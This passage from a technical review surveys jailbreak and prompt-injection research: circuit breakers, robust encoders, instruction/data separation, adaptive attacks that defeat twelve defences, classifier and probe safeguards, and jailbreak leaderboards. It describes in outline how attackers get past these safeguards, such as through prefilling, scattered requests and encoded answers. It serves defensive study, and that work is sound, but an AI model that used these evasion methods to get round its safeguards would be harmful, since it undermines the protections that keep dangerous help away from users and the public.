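Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $\Delta$ is the set of permitted changes, and $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss that is high when the model answers harmfully. For text, the permitted changes are token swaps or added tokens, and the inner search takes a lot of computation. According to Robey and colleagues, GCG runs the model about 256,000 times to produce one suffix, and training would need a new search for each example at each step.

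Developers can save computation by collecting attacks once and training on the fixed set, but the model may then learn to recognise only those attacks. They can also search for attacks during training by using gradients to adjust the prompt's embeddings directly, which takes a few steps. This search covers many small changes to the embeddings, but a request rewritten as a story may differ far more, so a model that resists the small changes may still fail on new wording.

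Circuit breakers, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, act on the model's internal vectors while it processes harmful content. Leaving out the weights that balance its two parts, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0, \cos(h'(x_{\text{harmful}}), h(x_{\text{harmful}}))\big) + \lVert h'(x_{\text{harmless}}) - h(x_{\text{harmless}}) \rVert_2$$

where $h$ is an internal vector of the original model and $h'$ is the corresponding vector of the model in training. The first part pushes the vectors for harmful content at least a right angle away from their original direction. For example, (3, 4) might become (4, −3). Later layers then receive something they can't use to continue the harmful answer. The second part keeps the vectors for harmless text where they were.

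Circuit breakers should in principle work no matter how an attacker got the model to start answering. But the training covers only the harmful vectors that its examples produce, and a new kind of prompt may lead to the same answer through different vectors. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) reached a 100% attack success rate against circuit breakers on HarmBench requests. They argue that adversarial training has produced meaningful robustness only when the training loop includes a search for attacks, and then only against the kinds of attack it searched for.

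### Robust image encoders

The inner search is much cheaper for pixels than for tokens. Developers can therefore train a new encoder $E'$ to give an altered picture nearly the same encoding that the original encoder $E$ gives the clean one:

$$\min_{E'} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \lVert E'(x + \delta) - E(x) \rVert_2^2\right]$$

No pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$. Because $E'$ gives similar outputs to $E$ on ordinary pictures, it can replace $E$ without retraining the projector or the language model. In computer vision, this kind of defence usually reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures somewhat.

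A robust encoder is well suited to stopping attacks that make a harmless-looking picture imitate the encoding of another one, as in Shayegani and colleagues' experiments. It offers much less protection against people who jailbreak a model for their own use, since they don't need to keep their changes to the image below $\varepsilon$. It also does nothing about an unaltered photograph of a dangerous object, because it encodes the object accurately and the language model still has to refuse.

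### Marking instructions and data inside the model

Other defences address the fact that text from all parties reaches the model as a single sequence of tokens. The simplest mark the boundaries with delimiters. StruQ and MetaSecAlign also train the model to follow instructions in one part of the input and ignore any in the part reserved for data. This separation is still only learned behaviour. Nasr and colleagues got past StruQ in every case they tested, mostly with text made to look like a system message.

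*ASIDE* (2025) proposes rotating the embeddings of data to distinguish them from those of instructions. It groups the numbers in each embedding into pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that $(a, b)$ becomes $(-b, a)$. A word whose embedding starts with 0.6 and 0.2 in an instruction would start with −0.2 and 0.6 in a document. The two versions have the same length and are at right angles, so any layer can in principle separate them. The rotation adds no weights, but the model must be trained to use it.

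An attacker can't undo the rotation by writing "system" in a document, which should make impersonation harder. But the rotation is differentiable, so white-box attackers can still use gradients to search for data that the model treats as a command. More importantly, such designs address prompt injection rather than ordinary jailbreaks, in which the harmful request comes from the user, whose text the model is supposed to treat as instructions.

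### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, and the original papers for most of these had reported attack success rates near zero. They used four kinds of attack. The first used gradients, and the second used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write better attack prompts. The third kept the most promising prompts and had a language model vary them. The fourth was a competition with more than 500 people. The table gives results for the automated attacks.

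| Defence | How it works | Result of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off text by its source | Over 95% success |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds optimised protective text | 98% |
| Circuit breakers | Redirects internal vectors for harmful content | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | Success in every case tested |
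| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect suspicious input | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Detects suspicious input | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a hidden task | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Compares the model's actions with and without the user's request | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

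MetaSecAlign had let through only 2% of a fixed set of attacks. The agents in *Claudini* also broke a version of this defence, using gradients. Nasr and colleagues, however, found gradient attacks on language models unreliable and recommend searching over text directly. Hiding the gradient gives little protection, because the other automated attacks don't use it. On a selected set of scenarios, the human participants together succeeded in all of them, compared with 69% for the automated search.

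RPO and circuit breakers were the only defences the researchers tested on harmful requests, so the results are more informative about prompt injection than about jailbreaks. Success rates from different tests aren't comparable, so readers can't use the table to rank the defences. The researchers tested whether an attacker could break each defence, and deliberately set no tight limit on computation. A defence that fails this test may still make attacks slower and more expensive.

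### Separate classifiers around the model

A company that hosts a model can also check conversations with separate classifiers, as Anthropic does. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one classifier for the user's input and another that reads the answer as the model writes it. Both learn from synthetic examples based on a written list of permitted and forbidden content. An attacker must get a harmful answer from the model and get the conversation past the classifiers. This first system increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic.

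Checking a model's input and output separately can miss attacks that show only when the two are read together. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers got past an earlier system by scattering a request through harmless material, or by having the model answer in a code that made sense only alongside the question. These tricks can also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one trick and to 49% with another. The difference suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce accuracy less.

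Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. To save computation, they then put a cheap classifier in front and sent only suspicious exchanges to the expensive one. In the final system, the first check is a linear probe, which computes the probability of harm from the model's own internal vectors:

$$p = \sigma(W \cdot \psi + b)$$

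where $\psi$ joins the vectors from all layers at the current token, $W$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. By the paper's estimate for a model of 27 billion weights, a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights takes about 8 billion. A single odd token could trigger a false alarm, so the system averages the probe's scores over recent tokens.

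The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and a weighted average of their scores determined whether the exchange was blocked. The probe and the second classifier were less likely to make the same mistakes than two separate classifiers were, so combining them caught more attacks. Like the probe, the detector that Yin, Han and Li built uses internal signals, specifically harm signals that persist during attacks.

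Paid testers tried to get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them in at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Relative computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
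| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The drop in compute is large and clear, but the ranking by robustness is less certain because so few attacks succeeded. If the last system were as vulnerable as the exchange classifier, testers would find at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts nearly half the time. The tests also differed in the models protected and some of the questions. Together, though, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the rate of the older one.

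Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system, and none found a universal jailbreak, meaning here one that gets the system to answer all eight questions. The paid testers found none for the third system either, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

These results seem to conflict with those of Nasr and colleagues, who found that stacking detectors did not solve the problem, but the attackers had different information and goals. Nasr and colleagues gave their search the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which showed when a prompt had come slightly closer to success. An attacker facing a hosted service usually learns only whether the service blocked the exchange. Anthropic's testers also needed one method for many questions, which is harder than finding a separate prompt for each. Their failure shows that the attack takes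 a lot of effort under these conditions, but experts succeeded against the third system, so such attacks can still work.

### Fifteen hundred attacks on each hosted model

In July 2026, FAR.AI compared several companies' safeguards under the same conditions. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. Some carry the harmful request, for example inside a fictional document, while others add a persona, encode the text or send a fixed follow-up message. The techniques can form more than 100 million valid combinations. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose another 500.

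They tested all 1,500 on each model in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. They first tried each combination on eight requests per area. Those that succeeded on at least half were tried on 24 new requests, and those that passed again were tried on the full set of 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set in at least one area.

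| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The researchers found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. More than three quarters of the expert's combinations worked on Grok. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for Grok in the cyber area at $24, assuming the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

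A model could still have a very large number of universal jailbreaks even if a test of 1,000 random combinations finds none. If 0.3% of all combinations were universal jailbreaks, a sample of that size would include at least one about 95% of the time, but 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000.

The automated judges also missed 23.6% of real successes when checked against human labels, while wrongly counting 2.3% of failures as successes. If they missed that share of every combination's successes, a combination that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall short of the threshold. The miss rate must have been lower for the strongest jailbreaks, since hundreds passed. Still, the counts are probably too low, and even where the count is zero, some combinations may work most of the time.

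FAR.AI left out every method that adjusts an attack in response to the target, including GCG, because of the expense, so its test did not measure how well defences resist gradient searches. It tested requests turned into images of text, but does not describe testing images with optimised pixels. Timm and colleagues note that adaptive methods can be especially effective against the best-protected models, where fixed attacks tend to stop improving.

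Other evidence suggests the two zeros don't mean the models are secure. Cisco researchers got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns, according to Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. The article doesn't name the model versions involved, so they may not be the ones FAR.AI tested.

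Longer conversations often help attackers. In Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, attacks that developed over several turns succeeded more often than single messages against Claude Opus 4.5 (11.16% versus 2.19%) and GPT-5.4 (24.68% versus 2.74%), but less often against three of Amazon's models. FAR.AI's follow-up messages were fixed in advance, so they couldn't adapt to the model's replies.

Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards. This is plausible, but an external test can't separate the effects of the classifiers and the model's training. Capability alone doesn't seem to explain resistance. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) reported that capability scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation between models. The institute's testers had broken every system they tried,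 though for some models the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months.

The security startup Gray Swan has tested newer models in a different way. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons.

| Model, November 2026 | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
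| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates can't be compared with FAR.AI's counts, because one successful attempt achieves much less than a universal jailbreak. The rates also understate what an attacker can achieve with many attempts. In a public competition that Gray Swan ran the same month, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Only about a quarter of the participants broke even one model.

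### When the user runs the model

Classifiers protect a hosted model because the company decides what runs alongside it. Someone who downloads a model can leave them out, along with any software that shrinks a suffix's contribution to the template tokens. Defences trained into the weights come with the download, but the user can compute gradients against them, prefill the answer or retrain the model. Prefilling alone jailbroke nearly every open model in Struppek and colleagues' tests. Davies estimated that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones.

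Fair comparisons have to account for this difference. *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces a safety index from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, evaluates closed models through their developers' own services and open models locally without safety classifiers. This setup reflects what a motivated attacker would face, but the results are less informative about open models in commercial products, where the company running the model can add its own classifiers.

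FAR.AI's leaderboard included no open-weight models, but its researchers used a jailbroken copy of one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to write most of the test's harmful requests, along with sample answers for the scoring guide. They chose other open-weight models to rate the requests because closed ones often refused.

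## What published surveys cover and how they explain the weaknesses

Developers can respond to an attack by retraining the model, replacing its image encoder or adding a filter, and the right choice depends on which weakness the attack uses. Several surveys sort published attacks by cause to help developers choose. Four of them, from 2025 and 2026, often give different causes for the same attack.

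### Sixty-five works on multimodal models

Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, first sort attacks by the attacker's goal. Of the 65 works they characterise in full, 21 target safety, so fewer than a third concern jailbreaks. Twenty target the correctness of answers, 14 target control over the model's behaviour and 11 target its training, with one work counted in two categories.

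They then trace the attacks to five groups of weaknesses: how a model aligns and combines different kinds of input, how it processes each kind, how it follows instructions, flaws in its components, and its training. They place attention manipulation under instruction following, although attention is part of the architecture. Their training group mostly covers data that attackers poison to create hidden behaviour, with little on gaps in safety training.

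Of the 65 works, 58 involve images or video (4 of them video specifically) and 9 involve audio. The attacker has black-box access in 36 works, white-box access in 16, grey-box access in 4 and more than one level of access in 9. Jain and colleagues interpret the small audio and video counts as a sign of uneven research rather than lower risk.

The survey's selection rules also affect these figures. It includes only peer-reviewed work in English and excludes preprints, so the newest research is the most likely to be missing. This probably lowers the counts for audio and video, which are newer topics, although an extra search for audio attacks will have made up some of the difference. The effect on the access figures is harder to predict. Reviewers may prefer attacks on commercial services, which would raise the black-box share, but the survey gives no preprint figures for comparison.

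The researchers don't seem to have applied the rules strictly. Their reference list cites many of the works only as preprints, though some of these passed peer review. The distraction attack by Yang, Fan and colleagues, for example, appeared at a major computer vision conference in 2025. Two of the nine audio works, from 2017 and 2018, cover attacks on voice assistants and speech-to-text software and predate multimodal chat models.

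Some of the survey's 36 black-box works use gradients, so not all of them describe attacks that could be developed from a model's answers alone. In one, researchers optimised pictures on public encoders and then sent them to hosted chatbots, which gave wrong descriptions of 22% (Google's Bard) to 86% (Baidu's ERNIE) of them. *Jailbreak in pieces*, which needs the target's encoder, counts as black-box in the full list but as grey-box elsewhere in the survey.

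### Training, generation or unavoidable error

*From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations*, a 2026 survey by Zhou, Sun and Meng, covers 43 text attacks from 36 papers. It includes preprints because influential attacks such as GCG circulated long before formal publication. The survey divides the attacks mainly by the phase of a model's life in which the weakness arises.

The surveys attribute two weaknesses to training. Models see too few safety examples in some forms, such as rare languages and ciphers, and they pick up human habits, such as deferring to authority, that an attacker can exploit. The other two weaknesses, attention dilution and prefix dependency, arise when the model runs. Prefix dependency means that the model continues from the opening words of its response without reconsidering them.

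*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) explains jailbreaks through training alone. It extends a 2023 hypothesis by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, and gives every possible response a notional score for helpfulness and another for harmfulness. Competing objectives arise when both scores are high, because training then both encourages and discourages the response, and an attacker can get the model to put helpfulness first. Mismatched generalisation affects material that the model saw in pretraining but that safety training never covered. The paper adds a third cause, lack of robustness, for harmful material with too few safety examples to make refusal reliable.

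The two surveys differ on why prefilling works. Zhou and colleagues would explain it by the way a model generates text, while Peláez-González and colleagues class it as mismatched generalisation, a gap in training. Both factors probably contribute. Left-to-right generation makes the attack possible, but how well a model recovers depends partly on training, as *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* showed. Left-to-right generation is not unique to transformers, since Mamba, a language model design without attention, also writes one token at a time.

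The surveys also classify PAIR differently. Peláez-González and colleagues put it under competing objectives. Zhou and colleagues put it under both human habits and attention dilution, the latter because its conversation history makes the input longer.

In *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) cover both language models and vision-language models, and attribute jailbreaks to incomplete training data, ambiguous language and uncertainty in generation. They describe jailbreaks as a kind of hallucination, the usual term for a model's false output. They argue that jailbreaks are unavoidable because no dataset contains every fact, a model can misread what a user wants, and no checking procedure can remove every error in a finite number of steps.

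This conclusion rests on a single earlier paper, and the argument applies better to false statements than to jailbreaks. A harmful answer can be entirely accurate, and a model doesn't need to know every fact to refuse. Even if some failures are unavoidable, the argument doesn't predict how many, so it can't explain why success rates in *MMJailBench* differed so widely between models.

### One optimised picture in four schemes

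The table shows where one attack belongs in each survey. In this attack, someone who has a model's weights optimises the pixels of a picture until the model answers harmful requests.

| Survey | Class | What the class explains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Safety attack that exploits visual input processing and "safety bypass" | Why small changes to pixels can affect the answer | Whether the encoder, the projector or safety training failed |
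| Zhou and colleagues | Out of scope, but closest to GCG, under prefix dependency | Why a forced opening can be enough | Why pixels are easier to search than tokens |
| Peláez-González and colleagues | Lack of robustness, in the vision category | Why methods from computer vision work | What the encoder contributes |
| Chen and colleagues | Combined text and image perturbation, or transfer from a proxy model | What the attacker changes and needs access to | Why the model complies |

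"Safety bypass" describes what the attack achieves, so it can't be the cause. Jain and colleagues also classify the picture that Qi, Henderson and colleagues optimised on MiniGPT-4 inconsistently. They discuss it among attacks that combine several kinds of input, but their table of causes lists it as an attack through one kind. The first classification suggests a problem with how the model combines pictures and text, and the second suggests a problem with how it processes pictures.

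Peláez-González and colleagues explain poor robustness in two ways. In their theory, the safety data contain too few examples of some harmful material. When they discuss actual attacks, they say that a network can learn overly specific rules from noise in its training data, and small changes to an input then disrupt those rules. More safety examples might fix the first problem, but the second would probably require training on adversarial inputs.

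In Chen and colleagues' scheme, the same picture can fall into different classes depending on which model the attacker sends it to. If the attacker sends the finished picture to a second model, the attack becomes a proxy-model attack. Their combined class assumes that the attacker alters the text, so a picture sent with an unaltered request doesn't fit it well.

Jain and colleagues also propose that representations shared by many models contain a weakness. They cite a patch, a small optimised area of an image, that steered the output of several vision-language models across different tasks. This is weak evidence that models share a flaw in how they refuse, because a patch can steer output without overcoming refusal, and Schaeffer and colleagues' jailbreak images rarely transferred between models.

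### Inferring a cause from a successful attack

A successful attack shows that a model is vulnerable to an input, but not which part of the model is responsible. To find out, researchers can change one part and see whether refusal changes, as in the experiments on attention heads and suffixes.

Jain and colleagues infer weaknesses mainly from successful attacks. They cite none of the experiments that disabled heads, blocked attention or removed a refusal direction. One of their main sources on attention is *AttnGCG*, which influenced attention only through the input. Their closest example of an intervention inside a model is a backdoor defence that prunes neurons inactive on ordinary inputs, which provides no evidence about refusal.

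Zhou and colleagues cite three studies of models' internal workings, but only in their introduction, as background to the claim that the field lacks a full explanation. They cite three other studies as evidence for attention dilution. One found that models use information in the middle of long texts poorly, and another found that irrelevant details make models worse at solving problems. The third is about how much computation attention requires, not how much attention a harmful request receives.

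They also define dilution mathematically. If $x$ is the original request and $T(x)$ the altered prompt, the dilution factor is

$$D = \frac{|T(x)|}{|x|} \times \frac{A_{\text{distracting}}}{A_{\text{harmful}}}$$

where the vertical bars give length and $A$ is the total attention on each kind of text. Suppose a request of 20 tokens becomes a prompt of 200. If attention is spread evenly, the distracting text receives nine times as much as the request, and $D$ is 90. If the request keeps 90% of the attention, the second ratio is only 0.11, but the first raises $D$ to 1.1. Length already affects how attention is divided, so the formula in effect counts it twice. It also doesn't specify a head, a layer or a position at which to measure attention.

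The three researchers labelled each of the 43 attacks independently, using written definitions, and then settled their disagreements. They didn't calculate $D$ for any of the attacks. Attention dilution is the main label for 5 attacks, and 28 have it in some form. Those 28 include many-shot jailbreaking, although the evidence for that attack points more to learning from examples. GCG lacks the label, even though Ben-Tov and colleagues showed that its suffixes rely on attention from the template tokens. It does have the label for human habits, which is hard to reconcile with its gibberish suffixes.

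Zhou and colleagues then looked for correlations between these weaknesses and the practical features of attacks. They tested 99 pairs, and seven correlations were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. White-box prefix attacks, for example, tended to use unnatural text (a correlation of 0.57) and to avoid closed models (−0.53). Both tendencies follow from how gradient searches work, so the correlations reflect how researchers build attacks more than why models fail. The researchers warn that later attacks often copy earlier ones, so the 43 attacks are not independent, and that nobody can yet measure how much each of several mechanisms contributes to an attack's success.

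Peláez-González and colleagues acknowledge that the reasons safeguards fail are not well understood, but one attack they describe comes closer to testing a cause. It is based on the hypothesis that safety training mainly changes the first tokens of an answer. The attack blends the token probabilities of a capable, safe model with those of a weak, unsafe one. The unsafe model mostly determines how the answer begins, and the safe model gradually takes over but continues with harmful content. This supports the hypothesis because the safe model's weights stay the same and only the opening changes.

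Chen and colleagues summarise a more direct comparison, in which Pantazopoulos and colleagues tested three vision-language models against the language models they were built from. The vision-language models were easier to jailbreak. Pantazopoulos and colleagues attribute this to training on visual instructions, which they say made the models partly forget their safety training. The comparison is good evidence that adding vision can weaken refusal, but it doesn't fully separate the effects of training and architecture, because the developers also added an encoder and a projector.

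None of the four classifications cleanly separates flaws of the transformer from flaws of safety training. Zhou and colleagues come closest, but their division by phase doesn't quite match this distinction because training can reduce a weakness that appears only when the model runs. They built their scheme around transformers and expect that other designs may need additions. To attribute a weakness to the transformer itself, researchers would need to give different architectures the same safety training and compare how they fail.

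### Inputs and access levels with few studies

The 65 works that Jain and colleagues list include no white-box jailbreaks through audio or video, which is the clearest gap in the list. Three works cover audio jailbreaks, two with black-box access and one with grey-box access, and one covers a video jailbreak with black-box access. The white-box works on audio and video have other goals, such as false transcriptions, hidden instructions or garbled answers. The gap may be smaller in the wider literature, since Wen and colleagues' review includes a few jailbreaks that alter the signal.

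Grey-box jailbreaks are also rare, even though many products use public encoders. Only one of the four works listed as purely grey-box is a jailbreak. It optimises pictures or sounds so that their internal vectors match those of a harmful instruction, and it succeeded in up to 86.6% of cases. The number of grey-box jailbreaks would be higher if *Jailbreak in pieces* were consistently classed as one.

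For text, only 3 of the 43 attacks that Zhou and colleagues cover use partial information about how a model generates its answer, like token probabilities or data from a fine-tuning service. They warn that new services may reveal more, such as the confidence scores of a system that retrieves documents or the probabilities an AI agent assigns to its possible actions.

Peláez-González and colleagues found no research that used competing objectives in attacks through images. This was partly because of how attacks were classified. Chen and colleagues describe an attack by Ma and colleagues that pairs a picture of a dangerous character with an instruction to play that character, which arguably gives the model conflicting goals. *MMJailBench* has since tested pictures together with several ways of framing a request.

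Researchers have also rarely separated the effect of longer input from the effect of distracting text. Under Zhou and colleagues' labels, 20 of the 28 attention-dilution attacks both lengthen the input and distract the model, 8 only lengthen the input, and none only distracts. *LongGuard* separated length from harmless filler, but it tested whether guard models detect harm, not whether chat models refuse.
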